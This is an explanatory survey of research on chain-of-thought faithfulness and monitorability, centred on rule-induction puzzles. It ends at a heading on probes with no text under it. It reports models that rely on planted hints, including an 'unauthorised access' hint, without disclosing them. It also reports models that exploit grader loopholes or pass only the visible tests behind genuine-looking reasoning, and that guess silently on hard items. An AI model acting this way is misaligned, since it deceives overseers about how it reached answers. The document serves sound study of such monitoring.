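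The LessWrong contributor draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same link. Base models with lower perplexity consistently turn into finished models with more no-CoT ability, and draganover wants every leading lab to publish the relationship, as OpenAI has done. There is good reason to expect this link, because predicting text often requires a calculation that the text doesn't show. To predict the total at the bottom of a receipt, for example, a base model has to add up the prices without written steps, so training on prediction is partly training in this kind of computation. However, models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't show which of these factors causes the greater no-CoT ability.

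Looping is the architectural change that has drawn the most attention. A looped transformer passes each token through the same block of layers several times, which allows a longer chain of steps before each output token. Shortly before GPT-6 Astra was released, press reports said that it uses this design and that some or all of its reasoning might become invisible as a result. Raschka examined the claim in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of the article, he doesn't think looping is why Astra writes less. He argues that a stronger model needs fewer written steps because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

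The introduction to the translation also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the computation in current leading models, including Astra, is still less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, most of the improvement since GPT-4 has come from making better use of the available depth. Greenblatt's results fit this, at least loosely, since GPT-4 got 10.5% of the arithmetic expressions right and GPT-5.2 got 25%.

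Outsiders could check such statements if developers published an upper limit on how many steps their models can take in sequence without passing through readable text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm for calculating this limit. A model can't have silently derived a rule that takes more steps than the limit to find. It may also be unable to find some rules that take fewer, as the birth-year experiment shows.

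Competition mathematics may be a poor guide to rule induction. In a mathematics problem, the solver usually knows what to find, and much of the work is a chain of dependent steps. In a rule-induction puzzle, much of the work is searching for the rule, and a network could in principle test many candidates at once. Greenblatt suspects that mathematics is unusually sequential compared with other mental work. Induction might therefore suit a single forward pass better than arithmetic does, and tests in which models answer induction tasks directly give this idea some support.

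### When written reasoning lowers the score

Written reasoning made many models from 2024 and early 2025 worse at induction, even though it gave them more steps to work with. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 items from nine benchmarks, including ARC, list functions and translation into small artificial languages. Direct answers were more accurate than answers with a chain of thought by an average of 5.10 percentage points, a relative improvement of 20.42%. This implies an accuracy of about 30% for direct answers and 25% with a chain of thought. Two more elaborate ways of prompting for reasoning trailed direct answers by 8 and nearly 10 points.

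The difference was largest on grids and other symbolic puzzles. The researchers could vary the number of demonstrations on two of the benchmarks, and the advantage of direct answers grew as they increased it from 3 to 15.

One possible reason chain of thought lowers accuracy is that it puts several hundred tokens between the demonstrations and the answer, so the model may lose track of the pattern. To test this without any reasoning, the researchers had six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. When the researchers instead moved a model's written reasoning in front of the demonstrations and asked for a direct answer, accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answers with no reasoning.

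Distance can't be the whole explanation. On two benchmarks, the models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the puzzle, so something in the reasoning itself must have misled them. When Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested the steps separately, the models were worse at inferring a rule than at applying the correct one. A model that writes down a wrong rule then has to answer with that rule in its context.

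Differences between the experiments may explain why the recitation result seems to contradict Greenblatt's finding that filler helps. Greenblatt put the filler in the prompt, while Zheng, Chen and colleagues made the models produce it, which is a task in itself. Filler also did not help many of Greenblatt's older models, and very long filler often hurt even the newer ones. Whether extra tokens help probably depends on whether the model has learned to use them.

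The models often reached the right answer despite stating the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a small artificial language, they answered 16.65% of items correctly with a chain of thought, but they inferred the right rule and applied it correctly on only 5.32%. At least two thirds of the correct answers therefore came on items where the model had failed at one or both of those steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues suggest that silent pattern recognition continues alongside the written reasoning and sometimes produces the right answer when that reasoning fails. On this account, a direct answer relies on pattern recognition alone, without interference from a bad explanation.

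If these findings are right, a missing derivation is no reason to discount a correct answer from these models, since they often found the pattern better without written steps than with them. But a model answering without written steps could also have followed a different rule that gives the same answer.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by asking models for the rules themselves. They invented variants of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and gave the models short records of play to work from. In the chess variant, some pieces moved in ordinary ways and others followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The researchers paired every set of four from six ordinary rules with every set of four from six special ones, making 225 games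 (15 × 15).

Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Similar gaps appeared in the other games.

This is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it looks, because no model was tested both with and without it. Two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so differences in size or training may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule matched the real one, including rules it had stated itself. The Curse of CoT experiments avoid the first problem by testing each model with and without written reasoning.

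Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how reasoning could do harm. They treat the model's belief as a point at some distance from the truth, and let each step of reasoning move it:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise.

Here γ is how far the step moves the belief, and α is how well the step addresses the real question, from 1 (perfectly) to −1 (perversely). With γ at 0.5, a step with α = 1 halves the error and a step with α = −1 increases it by half, before any noise. They use a fuller version of this formula to derive an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which further steps do more harm than good.

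The ideal length of reasoning depends on how the steps change. If γ stays fixed, the noise averages zero, and the steps are independent and of the same typical quality, the expected squared error after each step is E′ = rE + c, where r and c are positive constants. Such a sequence can't fall and then rise, so reasoning can help at first and hurt later only if the later steps are worse than the early ones. That could easily happen if a model adopts a wrong rule early and spends the rest of its reasoning defending it.

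In 2025, Zheng, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models answering directly and did no better. Results for newer models suggest that reasoning can help. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum effort than at medium effort, and GPT-5.4 at high effort solved nearly all the letter-string analogies in a scrambled alphabet.

More reasoning evidently helps today's best models on long or difficult tasks. Neither result includes a run with reasoning switched off, so the old effect could still hold on short puzzles with many demonstrations, where it was strongest. An evaluator can check by testing one model on the same puzzles with and without written reasoning. If the answers are just as good without it, written reasoning may contribute little on easier puzzles.

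### Four tasks learned without words

Even if a model can find a rule without written steps, it may be unable to state that rule. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) tests this by training two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without written steps and then asking them to explain how they did them.

The simplest task was to sort a list of four to eight numbers in increasing order. Another was to find the best move in chess puzzles. A third, "Hot Square Capture", was a new game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece can capture only when it moves from squares that form a checkerboard pattern. The prompt never stated this rule, so the models could learn it only from examples of good moves.

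The remaining task used two tables, one matching Greek letters to numbers and the other matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the colour of the difference. If alpha was 17, beta was 5 and 12 was green, the answer for alpha and beta was green. The instructions left out the subtraction. Since both tables changed with every question, a model couldn't memorise the answers, and it is hard to see how it could get them right without computing the difference in some form. The researchers therefore knew that a faithful explanation should at least mention the subtraction.

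During training, both models got better at all four tasks. After a move, the researchers asked for a justification, and in a separate conversation they asked for the rules. Another language model with access to the real rules graded the replies. For chess and Hot Square Capture, the models' explanations didn't improve as their play did. The models confidently gave reasons that contradicted the rules of the game, including one about a "hot" square lying between the two pieces. They could correctly explain only the sorting task, and even there their explanations sometimes described the order as alphabetical.

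A correct explanation of sorting isn't much evidence of self-knowledge, either. When a model justifies its answer, it already has the sorted list, and increasing order is the obvious rule to suggest. The researchers found the same problem in a version of the table task that used addition. The trained model often said that it added the two numbers, but the untrained model gave the same rule about as often, although it had never learned the task.

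Evaluators who ask a model for its rule can use this control too. A correct self-report is stronger evidence when an untrained or uninvolved model would rarely suggest the same rule. A model can also misdescribe its method. One Claude model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one for a sum that its network had worked out differently.

The researchers also let the models reason in writing while they learned Hot Square Capture, rewarding them only for good moves. Both models learned to play well, but their reasoning was incoherent or unreadable, and neither could state the rules afterwards. When asked about the rules, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly replied that it didn't know the game.

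Some of this may reflect how narrowly the models had learned. Those trained to sort did noticeably worse when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. Long training on chess moves also damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about chess, so a bad explanation there might not be a failure of self-knowledge in particular. Both models are also small, and a larger one could do better, although gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and still failed.

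### Models that can describe what they learned

Other experiments have found that models can describe things their training data never stated. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered facts that all depended on something hidden. In one task, the training documents gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". The trained model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, with none of the distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of an unknown function during training and could then define the function. This ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and with more complicated functions.

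Betley and colleagues studied tendencies instead of facts in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They trained GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions about money, using data that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. When they asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold". Models trained to choose the safer option described themselves as more cautious. This comparison addresses the problem that spoiled the addition result, because models that were only guessing what an AI would say about itself should have given the same description after either kind of training.

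Models can also report quantities that guide their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as two flats or two holidays, using randomly chosen weights. Quiet surroundings might count twice as much as natural light, for example. The models could report the weights fairly accurately, and training them to do so improved their accuracy. Because random weights are hard to guess from common sense, this is some of the best evidence that a model can have some access to how it makes decisions.

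Several differences could explain why these models succeeded where the game players failed. One is that the successful reports mostly concern a lasting fact or preference, such as which city it is or how much quiet matters, while the table task requires reporting a step within a computation. A network might store "I prefer risk" in a form that influences both its choices and its self-description, but hold the number 12 only briefly between two lookups, leaving nothing to report.

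Familiarity probably matters as well. Language models already have the concepts "Paris" and "bold", and their training data contains plenty of text about them. A commenter on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* proposed that training can teach a rule either as a trait of the character the model plays or as a bare pattern-matching habit. A model that keeps choosing risky options can learn that its character likes risk, but no well-known kind of character turns Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them. The idea fits the results, but nobody designed these experiments to test it, and the successful models were also larger and in some cases had more varied training.

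In all of these experiments, the models learned their rules through training, which changed their parameters. Rule-induction tests like the list puzzle put the demonstrations in the prompt, so a model asked for its rule can solve the puzzle again instead of reporting on its earlier work.

*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, comes closer to separating the two. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even, and trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the records lacked. This advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Even on simple tasks, the model's success at predicting its answers does not show that it could describe how it produced them.

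The researchers who ran the four-task experiment and their readers discussed a way to test whether a model's description of the rules contains real knowledge. The trained model writes out the rules, and an untrained copy tries the task with those rules in its prompt. If the copy does better than it would with no rules, or with rules that another untrained copy made up, the description must contain useful information. An evaluator can do the same with a puzzle by giving a fresh copy of the model the stated rule without the demonstrations. Improvement would show that the rule is good, but the first model might still have reached its own answer another way.

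### People who follow rules they can't state

People also do things they can't explain. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had participants memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules, an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. He then told them that rules existed and asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed them. They did clearly better than chance but could say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning. They were in much the same position as a model that answers above the guess rate and offers no derivation.

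Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people's explanations of their own behavior often don't come from introspection. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

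Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people don't know what caused their choices, they explain them with common ideas about causes, such as that people choose stockings for their texture. In support, they described experimental situations to outsiders, whose guesses about the causes were much the same as the participants' explanations. The untrained model that guessed "addition" is in the same position as these outsiders. If someone without inside knowledge can give the same explanation, that explanation is poor evidence of inside knowledge, even when it is right.

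David Shanks and Mark St John objected in 1994 that researchers had asked participants the wrong questions in many experiments on implicit learning. Before concluding that people lack conscious knowledge of what they learned, a researcher has to ask about the information they actually used, and the question has to be as sensitive as the test of performance. Participants who sort strings correctly may have noticed that certain pairs of letters were common without ever learning the grammar. They would then fail to state the grammar even though they knew how they were sorting the strings.

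Good evidence supports this. In 1984 Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked people to mark the part of each string that made it acceptable or not, and the marks accounted for how well they sorted the strings. In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau found that participants who had studied only pairs of letters sorted whole strings nearly as well as those who had studied whole strings. In a related point about the stockings, Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that shoppers who worked from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse would end up choosing the pair on the right without ever using position as a reason.

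The same objection applies to language models. A model that has trouble inserting a number into a sorted list may have learned a narrower rule than "put the numbers in increasing order". If it describes some other rule, researchers should compare that rule with the model's own answers before calling it an invention. GPT-4's wrong rules for "wudsy" objects look much better by this standard, since they predicted nearly all of the labels GPT-4 gave.

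The two kinds of test also differ in sensitivity. Performance scores combine many items, each of which can detect partial knowledge, while an open request to explain the rules calls for a complete statement and reveals little to a grader if the model knows only part of the answer. A fairer question for the table task would offer a choice between adding, subtracting, multiplying and taking the larger number. If the trained model picked subtraction in 60% of 200 differently worded questions and the untrained model did so in 25%, some knowledge of the subtraction step would be affecting the trained model's reports, even if it could never describe the whole procedure unprompted.

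When a puzzle's demonstrations are in the prompt, any capable model can answer a multiple-choice question about the rule just by checking each option against them. The evaluator therefore needs options that all fit the demonstrations, such as "take the largest number" and "take the second item" when the largest number is always second. The evaluator can then compare the model's choice with its answers to items on which those rules give different results.

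## Whether a written chain of thought shows how the answer was reached

Suppose that before answering 8, the model wrote "9 is the largest of 2, 9 and 4; 7 is the largest of 1, 7 and 3; so take the largest of 5, 8 and 6." This text could have helped to produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The evaluator also gets a stated rule without asking for one.

A model could write a chain of thought without using it to reach its answer. Researchers often overlook this possibility. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model.

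### Text that carries the computation

The written text is part of the computation if the model writes "take the largest" and later forward passes use those words to compute the answer. Without the text, the model would then get the answer wrong. Alternatively, the model may compute the answer, 8, while reading the puzzle and then write the sort of reasoning that usually comes before such an answer. In that case, removing the text would not change the answer.

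*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and a shortcut around it. If all the relevant information goes through the chain of thought, a reader who has it should learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. The reasoning above passes this test, since anyone could get 8 from its last clause without seeing the puzzle. Passing doesn't show that the model relied on that clause.

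A model may also be able to reach the same answer both with and without written reasoning. Zheng, Chen and colleagues found that models often answered correctly after writing down a wrong rule, and checked whether the same models could solve those items without written reasoning. Among the correct chain-of-thought answers on list functions, cases where the written rule was wrong but the direct answer was right were 7.5 times as common as cases where the rule was right but the direct answer was wrong. On the artificial language MiniSCAN, they were 3.6 times as common. The direct answers came from separate runs, so they show what the models could do without written reasoning, which may differ from what they did while writing. Still, so many right answers after wrong rules are hard to explain if the models relied only on the written text.

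A chain of thought can correctly describe how a model reached its answer even if the answer didn't depend on the written text. For example, if the network compared the numbers and picked the largest without using the text, "take the largest" is still a correct description of what it did. Tests that remove or change the text measure whether the answer depends on it, which is only part of faithfulness.

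### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning

Several tests still in use come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. An evaluator can run the same tests on the list puzzle.

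The evaluator cuts the reasoning short after "9 is the largest of 2, 9 and 4" and makes the model answer at once. If the model still answers 8, it didn't need the rest of the text. But it may not have settled on 8 by that point in the original run, because a model that has to answer early can work out the rest without writing it down. If the answer changes to 5, the missing text probably mattered, but the interruption itself may also have caused the error, because the model rarely has to answer in the middle of a sentence.

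A single answer could be a guess, so an evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can record how likely it is to answer 8 after each clause. A rise from 35% to 95% at the clause that states the rule would suggest that this clause largely determined the answer. If the probability was already 95% before the model wrote anything, the text could have raised it only slightly.

The evaluator inserts an error by changing the last clause to "so take the smallest of 5, 8 and 6". An answer of 5 shows that the model uses its written reasoning. An answer of 8 is ambiguous, because the model may not have used the text, or may have used it but corrected "smallest" to match the demonstrations.

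Substituting a rival rule avoids this ambiguity. For the test item [8, 1, 5], the evaluator replaces the reasoning with "9 is the second number in its list; 7 is the second number in its list; so take the second number." This rule fits both demonstrations, so the model has no mistake to correct. If the model then answers 1 instead of its usual 8, the text can affect its answer. However, the model might not have needed the text to reach 8 in the original run.

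A paraphrase of the chain of thought might begin "No number in the first list exceeds 9." If the answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on the exact wording. This is informative only if another test has shown that the answer depends on the text at all, because otherwise a paraphrase wouldn't change it either. If the answer changes, it depended on something besides the text's ordinary meaning, perhaps a particular phrase or the extra computation that more tokens allow. Replacing the text with filler of the same length would help to tell these apart.

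Lanham and colleagues found that the models' dependence on their reasoning varied considerably with the task and with model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters scored as more faithful than smaller and larger models in the same family, which ranged from 810 million to 175 billion. A large model may score low just because it can solve more questions without writing anything, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models' explanations are more accurate.

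Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the cutting test to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. At each point in a trace, they forced the model to answer and asked a second language model whether the text so far indicated a final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the second model could tell what it would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the second model's judgments improved more nearly together as predictors of the final answer.

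They measured this by comparing how quickly the two accuracies rose over the trace. A difference near zero means that more text helped the reader about as much as it helped the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the factual questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions its text was less closely tied to its progress than DeepSeek-R1's was.

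Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. They don't apply this label to all reasoning. They found that passages where a model backtracked or suddenly realised something appeared almost only in responses where its internal confidence also shifted a lot, although the passage and the shift didn't reliably occur at the same point.

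A single trace can contain both text that helped produce the answer and text written after the answer was settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. An evaluator should therefore look for the derivation before this step, because a statement of the rule at the end may have come too late to affect the answer.

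### Planting a hint

Another test adds something to the prompt that an honest account of the reasoning should mention. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct options. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the cause. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this holds the reasoning approximately constant while the answer changes, which rules out the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

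For the list puzzle, the evaluator could add a line of metadata giving the answer as 5. Suppose a model that reliably answered 8 without the metadata then answers 5 and writes "take the largest odd number". This rule fits both demonstrations, and 5 is the only odd number in [5, 8, 6]. A reader who didn't know about the metadata would see a sound derivation of an unusual answer. It is easy to write such a justification for an induction puzzle because many rules fit a few examples. Comparing the answers to the two prompts shows that the metadata changed the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention it leaves out a cause.

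Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used this method on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another put it in metadata. After checking that the models had used the hints, the researchers counted how often the written reasoning mentioned them. Claude mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, including one that said the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

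The unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to be brief. The researchers also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and describe it more fully. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

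These figures cover only cases where a planted hint had influenced the answer, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's ordinary reasoning was false. Even in those cases, a trace can omit the hint and still describe other work correctly. When the hint is right, a model that failed a question once may also solve it properly on a second try, without using the hint, and so have no use of it to report. Anthropic also points out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning.

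Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models, although part of the difference may come from how researchers judge the traces. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance.

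Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, so the model has to address it, but it can use a right hint without comment. A remembered correct answer is much like a helpful hint. If the model treats it the same way, it is least likely to mention memory in its reasoning when its answer is correct.

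### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The best reply to all this is that the tests mostly used questions the models could answer without writing out their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish between whether a model needs to think out loud and whether it tends to. They argue that the need arises because a network's layers limit how many steps it can take in sequence without writing. To carry a result beyond the top layer, the model has to write a token, which the next forward pass reads at the bottom layer, so any longer chain of steps must pass through the text.

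If a model reliably solves a problem that it can't solve without a written chain of thought, some of the reasoning must have taken place in the text. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that all of it did, or that people can always understand the text. They expect it to be readable by default because models learn from human language.

Even on easier problems, an incomplete trace can be useful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers need enough information to monitor a model, not a record of every influence on it. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A student's rough work leaves out most of the student's thinking, but a teacher can still use it to find where the student went wrong. Similarly, the colour names in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning revealed its familiarity with ARC.

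Newer tests by OpenAI partly support the reply. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes three groups of tests, one inspired by Anthropic's hint study. They measure monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the reasoning can detect relevant features of the model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on the same work, reports that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning usually makes them more so. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer, because a trace can include more of the model's work and still omit one hint.

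The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. DeepSeek-R1's text tracked its progress much better on hard questions than on easy ones, as the necessity argument predicts. But Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports lower monitorability on harder tasks. On a hard question, a model may need to write out a lot of work and also rely on a hint, or it may give up.

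Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), gave models the rules of an artificial language and asked whether a given string obeyed them. As the rule sets and strings got longer, the models wrote less than a correct method would require and switched from valid methods to guessing. A yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so a single correct answer to a hard problem could be luck. The necessity argument therefore applies only to reliable success on hard problems.

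Many induction puzzles aren't hard enough to require written reasoning. Finding and applying a rule such as "take the largest number" takes few steps, well within what leading models could do in 2025 without writing them out. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more without it.

Testing the model without written reasoning helps show whether it needed that reasoning to solve the puzzles. If it solves 95% of similar puzzles without writing anything first, the text can have been necessary for only a few. If it solves 10% without written reasoning and 90% with it, most of its correct answers depended on writing something, and the evaluator has much better reason to study what it wrote. Written reasoning is more likely to be necessary in ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to remember the results of many moves, than in puzzles with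 short lists.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

Developers might train models to write informative reasoning even if the models don't need it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose rewarding a model for reasoning from which a reader can learn more about its answer. They measure this with mutual information, which here is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals.

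During training, the model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt. The basic score for each one is

ln p(answer | prompt, its own reasoning) − ln [average of p(answer | prompt, reasoning k) over all the samples k].

Suppose the test item is [8, 1, 5], and the model has written one trace with the rule "take the largest" and another with the rule "take the second". It answers 8 with probability 0.9 after the first trace and 0.1 after the second. The average probability is 0.5, so the first trace with the answer 8 scores ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability of 8 were 0.5 after either trace, the score would be zero because the answer wouldn't depend on which trace the model had written.

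On the original item, [5, 8, 6], both rules give 8. If the model answers 8 with probability 0.98 whatever it writes, every trace scores zero, even a perfect derivation. Mutual information can't reward a trace for predicting an answer that was already almost certain, so this training would have little effect on easy puzzles unless developers chose items on which the model's answers vary.

Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the reasoning can help a reader predict any property of the output, such as whether it follows the intended rule. The reasoning can raise an ideal reader's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information it adds about that property. If I is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. Real readers may gain nothing, because the information could be in a form they don't understand.

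In the main experiments, models with 7 billion parameters wrote code, solved mathematics problems or translated theorems into a formal language. Each task had a loophole. In mathematics, for instance, the answer-checking program accepted any negative number. Some models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that used the loophole, so the written reasoning did not show how they reached the answer.

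The table shows another model's ratings, from 0 to 4, of how completely the reasoning covered what was needed to reach the answer. In the second row, a monitor also checked the reasoning and gave a higher reward when it detected no sign of cheating.

| Rewards during training | Coding | Mathematics | Formal theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
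| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The new reward made a large difference in formal theorems and almost none in mathematics, where the ratings had already risen. Readability hardly varied, with every rating above 3.9. The coding model's reasoning got full marks for readability when its coverage was only 0.81, so an evaluator who judged it by readability would have been badly misled.

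A model could raise its score by copying the answer into its reasoning, since "8, so the answer is 8" predicts the answer perfectly without explaining it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. Average mutual information did not increase meaningfully, and deliberate gaming was rare. The experiment still shows why a high score requires a separate check of the text itself.

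The follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), turns the idea into a separate training stage with no reward for correct answers. This stage concentrates on the least informative traces and penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered the ratings of its traces, and then applied the new stage. On science questions, this recovered 56.3% of the loss in ratings while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

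In a more direct test of faithfulness on the coding task, the starting model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that worked only for the visible tests. After training, its reasoning more often described the program it wrote, and cutting the reasoning short affected the outcome more. On a group of safety questions, however, cutting the reasoning short had no more effect than before training.

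Another measure was the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than a set threshold. On the science questions, this share rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5% for the model with its original, longer reasoning, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The training seems to make reasoning more informative, but the evidence that it makes answers depend on the reasoning is weaker. None of these experiments used rule-induction puzzles.

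### What a summary leaves out

When a provider shows only a summary of the chain of thought, the reader can lose important details about how the model reached its answer. For the list puzzle, the full text might read "8. Largest works for both. Second number works too. Go with largest." A summary could turn this into "I compared the demonstrations and found that the rule selects the largest number." Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits that the answer came first and that the model noticed a rival rule and gave no reason for rejecting it.

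*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that full traces contained about five times as much reasoning as the summaries, and that 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it. In those nine cases, the model can't have first reached the answer through the written derivation, although it may have used the derivation as a check. The problems came from a 2025 mathematics competition, so the model may have remembered the answers. A summary that put the derivation first would hide the fact that the answer came before it.

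Changing the summary and asking again would reveal little about how the model reached its answer, because the model didn't use the summary. Hint tests also become ambiguous, since either the model or the summariser could have left out a hint that the summary doesn't mention. Young found a similar loss between reasoning and final replies. A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the difference could also arise because replies are shorter and serve a different purpose.

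*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test and report whether the traces represent the model's decision process. An outside evaluator who sees only a summary of the trace has to leave that test to the provider, but can still use the number of reasoning tokens as evidence. Petty and colleagues warn that models with hidden reasoning can switch to guessing on hard items without any sign of it in the answer, which they call "quiet quitting". If the token count falls as the puzzles get harder, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the model has stopped working them out.

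## Looking inside the model for the rule

When a model answers "8" and writes nothing else, the only record of how it reached the answer is inside the network. Anyone who has the model's parameters can rerun the prompt, save the numbers the network computes along the way, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Such experiments can show that the network represents a rule and that its answer depends on that representation, whereas test answers and explanations can only suggest this.

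Researchers call the saved numbers activations. At each layer, the network holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each vector has 2,304 numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of the list puzzle can combine information from the demonstrations and the test item. A person could not recognize the rule "take the largest" by looking at those numbers.

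### Reading the rule with a probe

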